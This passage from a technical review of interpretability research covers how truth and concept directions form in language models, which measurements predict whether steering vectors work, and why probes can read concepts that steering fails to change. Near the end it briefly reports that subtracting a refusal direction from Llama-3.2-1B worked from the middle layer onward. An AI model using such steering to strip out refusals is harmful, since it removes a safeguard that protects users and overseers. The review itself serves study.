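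$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1 - \rho)\log_2(1 - \rho)$$

The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues could follow how a one-layer transformer detects the difference. The subject adds a vector for its usual attribute and subtracts one for itself. The attribute does the reverse, adding its usual subject and subtracting itself. For "France, Paris" everything cancels. For "France, Rome" four terms remain:

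$$\text{Paris} - \text{Rome} + \text{Italy} - \text{France}$$

False statements therefore produce longer vectors, but the leftovers point in many directions around the true statements, so no flat boundary can separate true from false. Normalization, the standard step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, creates the direction that separates them. Suppose true statements sit at $(0, 1)$ and false ones at $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, 1)$, where all of them share the second entry. No straight line separates the true point from both false ones. After rescaling to length 1, the true point is still $(0, 1)$, but the false ones are at about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The second entry is now larger for the true point, so a straight line can separate it from both false ones. Rescaling also magnifies the model's prediction after a true statement, which makes the model more confident that the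 next statement will be true.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of such a model, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. Truth became detectable with a linear probe only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. This happened even when 99.9% of the examples were true, but never when all of them were. Small transformers trained on ordinary English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false, went through the same two stages.

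Llama-3-8B wasn't trained this way, but it behaves as the theory predicts in some respects. When a question about which language someone speaks came after two false sentences instead of two true ones, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise its probability again. This doesn't show that Llama learned its direction the way the toy model did, and Ravfogel and colleagues think there are probably other ways to learn one. "Truth" here means only agreement with what the training text usually says. Whether one truth direction works for many kinds of statement is a separate question.

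### When word statistics produce other shapes

If text can favor directions, it can also favor other shapes. The clearest account comes from simple word vectors, which a program learns purely from how often words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. To a good approximation, training makes the dot product of two word vectors match how far they exceed chance:

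$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Suppose gender and royalty independently affect how often two words appear together relative to chance. Their effects on this ratio multiply, so their effects on its logarithm add. Each word's vector can then be the sum of a gender part and a royalty part, so "king" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman". Daniel Korchinski and colleagues developed a theory of this kind in 2025 for concepts with a few distinct values.

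Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended it to concepts that vary continuously. They found that how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. January stands to March roughly as June stands to August. They proved that this symmetry forces the word vectors into waves. For an angle $\theta_i$ marking a month's place in the year, the two strongest components are proportional to:

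$$(\cos \theta_i,\; \sin \theta_i)$$

The dot product of two such vectors depends only on the gap between the months, as it must to match the text. The months therefore lie on a circle, which no single direction can represent. Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts that they lie on an open curve. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, where the volume of writing about particular years breaks the symmetry.

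The theory also explains why linear probes can read a year from a curve. A sum of enough waves approximates a straight line, and the squared error of the best probe falls roughly in proportion to the number of components it uses. So an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model stores the quantity along one line.

Karkada and colleagues also reset the co-occurrences between months to chance level, and the months still formed a circle. Words like "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too, and each month's associations with them are enough to determine its position on the circle. A concept's geometry can therefore depend on much of the vocabulary, which makes it robust to gaps in the data.

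*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same reasoning to nested categories. The WordNet database arranges words in a tree, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in the tree appear together more often in text. If co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in the tree, the strongest component that separates its branches splits the broadest categories, such as plants and animals. Weaker components split narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Word vectors and the output word vectors of Google's Gemma 2B both matched this pattern much better than shuffled vectors did.

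A neat geometric arrangement of directions is poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for using it. Kiho Park and colleagues had reported that the direction distinguishing a bird from other animals is nearly perpendicular to the direction for being an animal. That would be useful, since a model could turn a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. Nava and Wyart later got almost the same angles from co-occurrence counts alone. They also conclude that usefulness doesn't drive the arrangement, but their results show only that the arrangement can arise without it.

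### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

Like Park and colleagues' proofs, almost all of this theory leaves out the middle layers, where researchers usually find the best directions. The truth probe on Llama-3-8B, for example, worked best at layer 11 of 32. Jiang and colleagues, like Zhao and Thrampoulidis, let training choose the vector for each context freely, as if no network had to compute it. The word-vector models have no middle layers.

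The architecture makes directions in the middle layers plausible. Layers add to the residual stream, so a direction written in the middle reaches the end unless a later layer cancels it. Attention and multilayer perceptrons also begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so they can easily pick up directions. But a multilayer perceptron then applies a nonlinear step, so it can also use information that no linear probe could recover. The architecture also doesn't explain why directions should be clearer in the middle than at the end, where the proofs apply.

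One possible reason is that the last layer has to predict a specific word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied what happens when each context appears only once in the training data, with a single correct next word, as is nearly always true of long passages. Existing theory predicts that the final activations for contexts with different next words would end up equally far apart, so their distances would no longer reflect similarity in meaning. In the paper's simplest experiment, small transformers read a color and a shape and predicted a label such as "red circle". Early in training, the activations for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares, as they would be if each color and shape had its own direction. Over 10,000 passes through the data, this pattern faded and the activations moved toward the predicted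 equal spacing.

In a simplified version of the model, they traced the early stage to shared inputs. Each context's activation is a sum of vectors for its features, so adjusting the vector for "red" moves the activations of all red examples at once. This gives a reason for directions to form that doesn't depend on the last layer's dot products or on which words follow which contexts.

The fading was strongest near the output, and in the color-and-shape experiment the earlier and middle layers could keep the similarities in meaning. That would fit the pattern in large models, where the middle layers look best. However, in two experiments with more complicated artificial languages, the upper layers often carried strong traces of both meaning and label. Large models also train on most of their text only about once, so they may never reach the late stage. The explanation is reasonable, but it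 is still only a guess.

In large models, the evidence for any of these causes rests on resemblance and correlation. Researchers have tested whether changing the training data changes the geometry, with mixed results, but only in small transformers and word vectors. A direct test would train two copies of a larger model on text that differed only in how often certain facts appeared together, or in how consistently false claims appeared near each other, and compare the resulting directions.

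The theories also explain little about behaviors such as flattering a user or refusing a request. They cover words, facts and the truth of short statements, all learned from enormous amounts of text. Behaviors like flattery and refusal extend over many words, and developers shape much of them in a later round of training on far less data. A direction for such a behavior might reuse something the model had already learned from ordinary text, or the later training might create it. None of these results shows which of these happens.

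## Which measurements predict that one direction will work?

Adding a difference of means to a model's activations sometimes has almost no effect. Testing a direction by steering takes many runs of the model, across layers and multipliers, so researchers have looked for measurements on the activations that predict which directions will work.

### Steering that backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues applied the same recipe to 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most of these test for a trait or an opinion, such as narcissism or a preference for quick rewards. Each question has one answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. They appended each answer to the question, recorded the activation at the answer, and averaged the differences between the paired activations to get $m$. Then they added multiples of $m$ from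 −1.5 to 1.5 while two chat models, Llama 2-7B and Qwen 1.5-14B, answered new questions.

Let $M(\alpha)$ be the average log odds of the answer that shows the behavior against the one that doesn't, when the multiplier is $\alpha$. Steerability is the slope $s$ of the straight line that fits these averages best:

$$M(\alpha) \approx s\,\alpha + c$$

If the slope is 2, adding $m$ once multiplies the odds of the behavior by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A negative slope means that adding $m$ makes the behavior less likely.

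Slopes for individual questions varied widely within every dataset. Llama's slopes clustered around a high value on questions about accepting changes to its own goals, but formed two clusters on questions about quick rewards. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had slopes in the wrong direction, so a small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions.

The answer format explained some of this variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" showed the behavior equally often, as did "Yes" and "No", but steering still usually worked better when the target answer was "Yes". In some datasets it also worked better toward one letter than the other, and which letter depended on the dataset. These differences accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it was unexplained.

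Behaviors that steered well in Llama also tended to steer well in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model, but two models are weak evidence for that. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many models didn't improve and some got worse. Because the methods differ, these results don't refute the claim, but they are a good reason to repeat the test on any new model.

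### Do the pairs agree on a direction?

A steering vector is the average of the differences between contrastive pairs, and it can be unlike any of them. For example, if four pairs have the differences $(2, 0)$, $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$, their average is $(1, 1)$.

Directional agreement measures how far this has happened. If $\delta_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ is the difference for pair $i$, it is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector:

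$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot m}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|m\|}$$

In the example, every pair's difference has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the average. Adding $(1, 1)$ moves an input of the first kind only half as far along the first axis as its own difference would, and also moves it along the second axis, where its own difference is zero.

Whether that matters depends on the model. We can also write each of the four differences as $(1, 1)$ plus or minus $(1, -1)$. If the model uses only the $(1, 1)$ part and the rest reflects the wording of the questions, steering with the average will work perfectly. The differences are the same whether or not the model uses the $(1, -1)$ part, so directional agreement can't distinguish the two cases.

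Disagreement between pairs can also explain steering that backfires. If three pairs differ by $(2, 0)$ and a fourth by $(-2, 0)$, the average difference is $(1, 0)$. Adding it pushes the fourth input in the direction opposite to its own pair's difference.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured agreement for 36 datasets of this kind in Llama 2-7B-Chat. They computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. On datasets with higher agreement, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

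Differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel, so their average, the steering vector, is short. In Braun's thesis, individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even in the most steerable datasets the differences are far from identical. The relative spread of the lengths was similar in the most and least steerable datasets, which suggests that using a single multiplier isn't the main problem.

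Braun and colleagues also tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts. They compared seven combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five example questions with answers. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the prompt type, and on 3% to 50% within individual datasets.

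Vectors for the same behavior built from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular. Yet behaviors that could be steered well with one prompt type could usually be steered well with the others. This supports the view that how well steering works depends more on the behavior than on exactly how the vector is built. Finding a direction that works also doesn't show that it is the only one.

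In the same experiment, adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors didn't steer better. When the prompts had an instruction but no filled-in answer, a vector from 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most datasets. With only a filled-in answer, that took about 150 pairs. The instructions probably increased agreement because every pair contained the same two, so part of the difference was the same each time. Braun tested all of the vectors on questions without instructions, which may have put those built with instructions at a disadvantage. Still, agreement seems useful for comparing behaviors when the prompts are built the same way, and much less useful for choosing how to build them.

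### How much do the two classes overlap?

Another approach ignores the pairing and asks whether activations with and without the behavior form separate groups. Project every activation onto the steering direction, and let $\bar{p}_+$ and $\bar{p}_-$ be the two average projections and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations. The discriminability index is the gap between the averages relative to the spread:

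$$d' = \frac{|\bar{p}_+ - \bar{p}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}}$$

If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, a cutoff halfway between the averages then misclassifies about 2% of activations. If the standard deviations are 2 instead, $d'$ is 1 and the cutoff misclassifies 31%.

In Braun and colleagues' data, a high $d'$ was also associated with more effective steering and fewer reversals. The two groups overlapped heavily along the steering direction in the least steerable datasets and not at all in the most steerable ones.

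Agreement and $d'$ were correlated in these datasets, but agreement can be high when $d'$ is low. Suppose two questions have projections of 0 and 10 without the behavior, and 1 and 11 with it. Both projections increase by 1, so agreement is perfect. But the two questions are so far apart that the projections with and without the behavior overlap almost completely, and $d'$ is only 0.2.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared directional agreement with three other measurements. The most successful was the signal-to-noise ratio:

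$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the variance across all dimensions. The ratio includes scatter in every direction, whereas $d'$ includes only scatter along the steering direction. For example, if the group averages are 2 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the steering direction and 3 along one other axis, $d'$ is 4 but the signal-to-noise ratio is only $4 / 18.5$, or about 0.22.

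Manifold capacity is more elaborate. Draw the smallest convex region around each group of activations, then project both regions onto randomly chosen dimensions. Let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still usually separates them:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{2}{N_{\text{crit}}}$$

Two groups that stay separate in 20 random dimensions have a capacity of 0.1. If they need 200, it is 0.01.

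Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pair differences really occupy. For each difference, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbor among the other differences and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. A standard form of the estimate is:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i} \ln\left(r_{i,2} / r_{i,1}\right)}$$

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbor is often much farther away than its nearest, but in a space of many dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. If the second neighbor is always 10% farther away, the estimated dimension is about 10. One might expect a single direction to work less well when the estimate is high.

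Bhattarai and Alhanai tested these measurements in six instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets about traits and opinions, five about truth and seven about safety. They computed the vector and the measurements from half of each dataset, and the steerability score from the other half. The table gives the correlation of each measurement with steerability.

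| Measurement | Range across the six models | Adjusted for layer | Adjusted for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Adjusting for layer shows whether a measurement predicts which behaviors are steerable, and adjusting for dataset shows whether it predicts which layer to steer for a given behavior. The signal-to-noise ratio predicted both. Across all the data, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, explaining 58% of the variance.

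Intrinsic dimension was almost useless for predicting how well steering would work. A higher dimension mostly went with worse steering for traits and opinions, but with better steering for truth and safety. Differences in topic and wording also add dimensions, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the behavior itself is complicated. None of these measurements tests whether the path from one group to the other is curved.

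There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.76 correlation. First, some of it could come from the length of $m$ alone. Steerability is the effect per multiple of $m$, so a longer $m$ gives a bigger push for the same multiplier, and the signal-to-noise ratio also has the length of $m$ in its numerator. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the trait and opinion datasets, where the full ratio generally predicted better than the squared length alone, except in one Qwen model. This suggests that scatter matters too, but steering with vectors of equal length would be a cleaner test. Second, the data points aren't independent, because each dataset appears once for every layer and neighboring layers tend to behave similarly. The evidence is therefore closer to 38 cases per model than to the many hundreds in the calculation.

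### Why would separation predict steering?

Bhattarai and Alhanai's explanation is that a high signal-to-noise ratio means the recipe has found the right direction. In a real model nobody knows the right direction, so they built artificial activations that had one:

$$h = z_0 v_0 + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots$$

The value $z_0$ was slightly higher on average in the group with the behavior. Between 20 and 120 other directions were active at a time, with values unrelated to the behavior. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed $m$ from 400 pairs and compared it with the true direction $v_0$. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between $m$ and $v_0$. Its correlation with the number of active directions was only −0.33, and it had no relationship with how much the directions overlapped. Directional agreement gave nearly identical results.

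A short calculation shows that this result follows almost entirely from the setup. The unrelated values have the same distribution in both groups, so with enough pairs they would cancel. With $n$ pairs, what remains of them in $m$ has a squared length of about $T/n$, where $T$ is the total variance in the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio. The rest of $m$ lies along $v_0$. The share of its squared length that points the right way is therefore:

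$$\cos^2(m, v_0) \approx 1 - \frac{T/n}{\|m\|^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{n \cdot \text{SNR}}$$

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine similarity of 0.71, and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97.

In the artificial data, a bad direction always results from too few pairs, but in real models a direction can fail even when more pairs would barely change it. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. About a third of the test questions still moved the wrong way, so the problem in those cases must be something other than sampling noise. Two problems absent from the artificial data could explain this. The behavior may correspond to different directions in different questions, or the vector may contain something that regularly accompanies the behavior in the dataset but isn't part of it.

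The cause is still unknown. Bhattarai and Alhanai say that a third factor could produce both good separation and good steering. Braun suggests this factor could be whether the model has a coherent linear representation of the behavior, but points out that nobody can yet control this representation to test the idea.

### Does the direction favor the right word?

The measurements so far use only the activations. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, takes into account how the model will turn them into words. A technique called the logit lens takes the last layer's dot products with the word vectors $u_y$ and computes them early, from the activation at a middle layer $\ell$, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. Billa's measure, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the correct next word $y_i$ gets the highest score:

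$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\arg\max_{y}\; u_y \cdot \text{norm}\!\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right) = y_i\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and "norm" is the rescaling the model usually applies before the output. The measurement requires one pass through the model for each prompt and some extra multiplications, but no training.

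If the rest of the network passes the activation along without much change, adding $m$ to it raises the score of word $y$ by roughly $u_y \cdot m$. Steering should then work if this product is large for the target word and small for others. The assumption that the activation changes little is most plausible near the end of the network.

Billa tested the measure on 24 simple distinctions, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood, using matched templates and similar numbers of examples. For each distinction, Billa compared the highest accessibility at any layer with the most that steering could raise the target word's probability. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. Accessibility measured in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well, with a correlation of 0.88, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability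 carries over between models.

Many of the distinctions scored close to zero on both measures, which makes a high correlation easier to get. When Billa kept only the 9 to 14 distinctions per model with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three. The matched design also matters. When Billa compared dissimilar tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and could easily have been chance.

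Accessibility was good at identifying which layers to steer. At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where people commonly steer as a rule of thumb, accessibility was zero for all five of Billa's main tasks and steering did almost nothing. When Billa tried to redirect prompts about London to Paris, steering at the middle layer didn't change the text, but steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris.

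Accessibility didn't always predict whether steering would work. For odd and even numbers, accessibility in Gemma was 0.27, but steering barely changed the target word's probability. The steering vector favored more than 13,000 other words over "odd". Accessibility shows that the model's own activations lead to the right answers, but the difference between two average activations may not. On geography questions, accessibility was slightly higher at the last layer than at layer 22 (0.28 against 0.26), but steering at the last layer had about a thousandth of the effect.

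Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before the output step. Comparing its accuracy with $A_{\text{lin}}$ gives three cases:

| Nonlinear probe | Output layer ($A_{\text{lin}}$) | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The answer isn't there yet, so no steering method can work |
| High | Low | The answer is there in a nonlinear form, so the difference of means fails |
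| High | High | The difference of means works |

The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe didn't help in choosing a layer to steer. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including the first, where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the most effective layer for steering.

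This shows that high probe accuracy isn't enough to predict steering, but the probe test was a little weak. The target word for sequences was "November", the right answer to only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probe's task was to separate those prompts from the rest, as the setup suggests, it could score almost 98% by never answering "November". Braun's thesis has a similar weakness. It reports that trained linear classifiers separated even the least steerable datasets with little or no overlap, but they were tested on the same activations they were trained on. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on a stricter test might predict steering better, although a concept can be perfectly readable even when its direction doesn't steer the model.

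### Does a gap show that the encoding is nonlinear?

In Billa's middle case, the nonlinear probe succeeds and the output layer fails. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly, which would decide which method to try next. But $A_{\text{lin}}$ tests only one linear readout, the one in the model's last layer. Suppose a middle layer stores London or Paris along the axis $(0, 1)$, the output layer reads along $(1, 0)$, and later layers rotate the first axis into the second. The output layer would fail at the middle layer and the nonlinear probe would succeed, but a linear probe would also succeed, because the encoding is linear along an axis the output layer doesn't read.

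Billa's own results suggest that this accounts for part of the gap. A tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first applies a learned linear correction to each layer, raised the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. A linear correction could not do this if the information were available only in nonlinear form.

The tuned lens didn't close the gap completely, and Billa takes the remainder as confirmation of nonlinear encoding. However, the tuned lens was trained on general web text, while the nonlinear probe was trained on the test tasks themselves. The nonlinear probe reached 100% on geography, even though the model's top prediction was right for only 60% of those prompts. The probe may have learned some of the answers, or the format of the questions, during training instead of decoding the answers from the activations. A fair comparison would train a linear and a nonlinear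 correction on the same prompts and test both on new ones. Until someone does that, it is safer to describe the middle case as information that is present but that the output layer can't yet decode.

That description is compatible with steering by a single direction, and refusal seems to be an example. In a small demonstration on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa found that subtracting a refusal direction worked from the middle layer onward. Refusal has no single correct next word, so Billa instead measured separability, or how well the direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Across layers, separability had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering. It may therefore be the more useful measurement for behaviors that extend over many words, while accessibility may work best when the goal is a particular word.

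### From one answer to a whole response

Almost all of this evidence comes from difference-of-means vectors tested on multiple-choice answers or single words, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Results are less encouraging when models write freely.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, personas and writing styles, and had GPT-4.1 score the responses. The separation between positive and negative examples didn't predict the scores (correlation −0.045).

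The apparent contradiction comes from a difference in measurement. Bas and Novak measured the separation without dividing it by the spread, an essential step in both $d'$ and the signal-to-noise ratio. Their paper also describes the separation inconsistently, as a difference between activations in one place and between trait scores in another. They judged steering by the average score afterward rather than by the change it produced, so a trait the model already showed would count as a success. Their result is good evidence against using raw distance but weak evidence against the other measurements. They also found that adding training examples reduced the raw distance while steering improved.

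Free text creates a further problem for any predictor based on a slope. As Bas and Novak increased the multiplier, the trait first became stronger and then weaker, while the responses became steadily less coherent. A straight line fitted to small multipliers can't show where the trait starts to weaken.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths, producing 1.4 million responses. A language model classified each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the response no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. Only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and method, but many of the strengths tested were obviously too low or too high. A wide range of strengths worked for some concepts, while for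 others a small increase turned under-steered responses into over-steered ones. The choice of prompt made less difference than the choice of concept.

A rule that is simple to state in words isn't necessarily easy to impose with a direction. Attempts to impose surface features such as emojis or capital letters succeeded 7% to 15% of the time, compared with 13% to 30% for behaviors such as asking a clarifying question.

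Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the unsteered model on the same text and compared the activations across layers. They trained a classifier to use these comparisons, rather than the training pairs, to predict which of the three outcomes would follow. On concepts it hadn't seen, its macro-F1 score, an average accuracy measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight, was about 0.7, compared with at most about 0.33 for random guessing. This method requires running the steered model, so it can't replace a measurement made beforehand, but it can predict the outcome for a particular prompt and strength.

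Geometry sometimes predicts steering better than a small trial run does, though. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports results for the effect on refusal of 89 directions from a sparse autoencoder, where there are no contrastive pairs to compare. The number of other learned directions crowded around each one predicted how easily it steered, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.44. Steering a little and measuring the change in refusals gave only 0.34. Both correlations are modest, so a developer would still need to test the direction at full strength.

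## Why can a direction read a concept and still fail to change behavior?

A probe can use anything in an activation that helps predict a label. The rest of the network may compute its output from something else, so steering can have no effect even at a layer where a probe is highly accurate, as Billa found. When steering fails, another direction might work if the probe found the wrong one, and another layer might work if the layer was wrong. If other computations in the model also depend on the direction, pushing along it by any fixed amount may not help.

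### Early tests of probes

Researchers first worried that probes were learning the task themselves instead of finding information the model had computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing which label goes with which word.

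A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small nonlinear network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo, since it could have memorized most of the answers. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe read parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but it was 5.4 points more selective on the second.

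Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT, a Google language model, and measured how well it still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no new classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Before any removal, BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94%.

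| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterward | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

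A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately after that information was removed. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

The phrase result is less surprising given that BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so the model only had to reproduce it. The removal also came just before the output, by which point earlier layers might already have used the phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

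### The best direction for reading

A probe can also point away from the difference between the classes when it works exactly as intended. Suppose activations have just two coordinates, and the averages with and without a concept differ only in the first. Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9:

$$m = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

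For bell-shaped noise, the best linear classifier uses the weights $w = \Sigma^{-1} m$:

$$w = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction $(1, -0.9)$ points about 42 degrees away from the difference of means, $m$. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but its noise is nearly a copy of the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels most of that noise. Along $m$, the class averages are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 1, and a cutoff halfway between them misclassifies 31% of activations. Along $(1, -0.9)$, the gap is still 1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.44 and the cutoff misclassifies only 13%. The same problem occurs in brain imaging, where *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns that a linear decoder can put a large weight on a part of the scan that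 contains no information, because doing so cancels noise.

Now suppose later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates. A step of length 1 along $m$ raises the sum by 1. The same step along the probe's direction adds $(0.74, -0.67)$, which raises the sum by only 0.07, so the probe's direction is almost useless for steering even though it is better for reading the concept. The step also produces unusual activations, because it raises one coordinate and lowers the other when the two normally rise and fall together. Its length is about three standard deviations of the ordinary variation along the probe's direction.

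*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a standard correction, which is to multiply the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix. Here $\Sigma w$ recovers $(1, 0)$. Researchers with labeled examples can also use the difference of means from the start, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for reading was never the best for steering. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also use the difference of means in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, but they note that it estimates how activations change with a concept only if the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled.

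### Reading a correlated property

The training data often doesn't control for other factors, and if one of them always accompanies the concept, both the probe and the difference of means will include it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Activations at some layer might predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both the activations and refusal. In that case, editing the later activations could leave refusal unchanged.

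One way to check a probe is to change the property in the input and see whether the probe's output changes to match, without retraining. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls this strong decodability. Weak decodability only requires the probe to work on new examples like those it was trained on. Passing the stronger test rules out many correlated properties, but whether steering along the direction changes behavior has to be tested separately.

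A probe trained to read a model's decision may instead be reading the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes to read the final answer while Qwen3.5-4B worked through puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probes were right 18% of the time, no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before. The rise could mean that the model had just decided, or only that the activation held the next word.

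To distinguish the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer, Han and colleagues probed the model's activations just before it named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to be named 96.6% of the time (chance was about 23%), while another, using the same activations, identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was about 19%). An "answer direction" found just before the model writes its answer might therefore control only which name comes next.

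The result doesn't apply to every model and task. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option it would mention. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

### Information that later layers ignore

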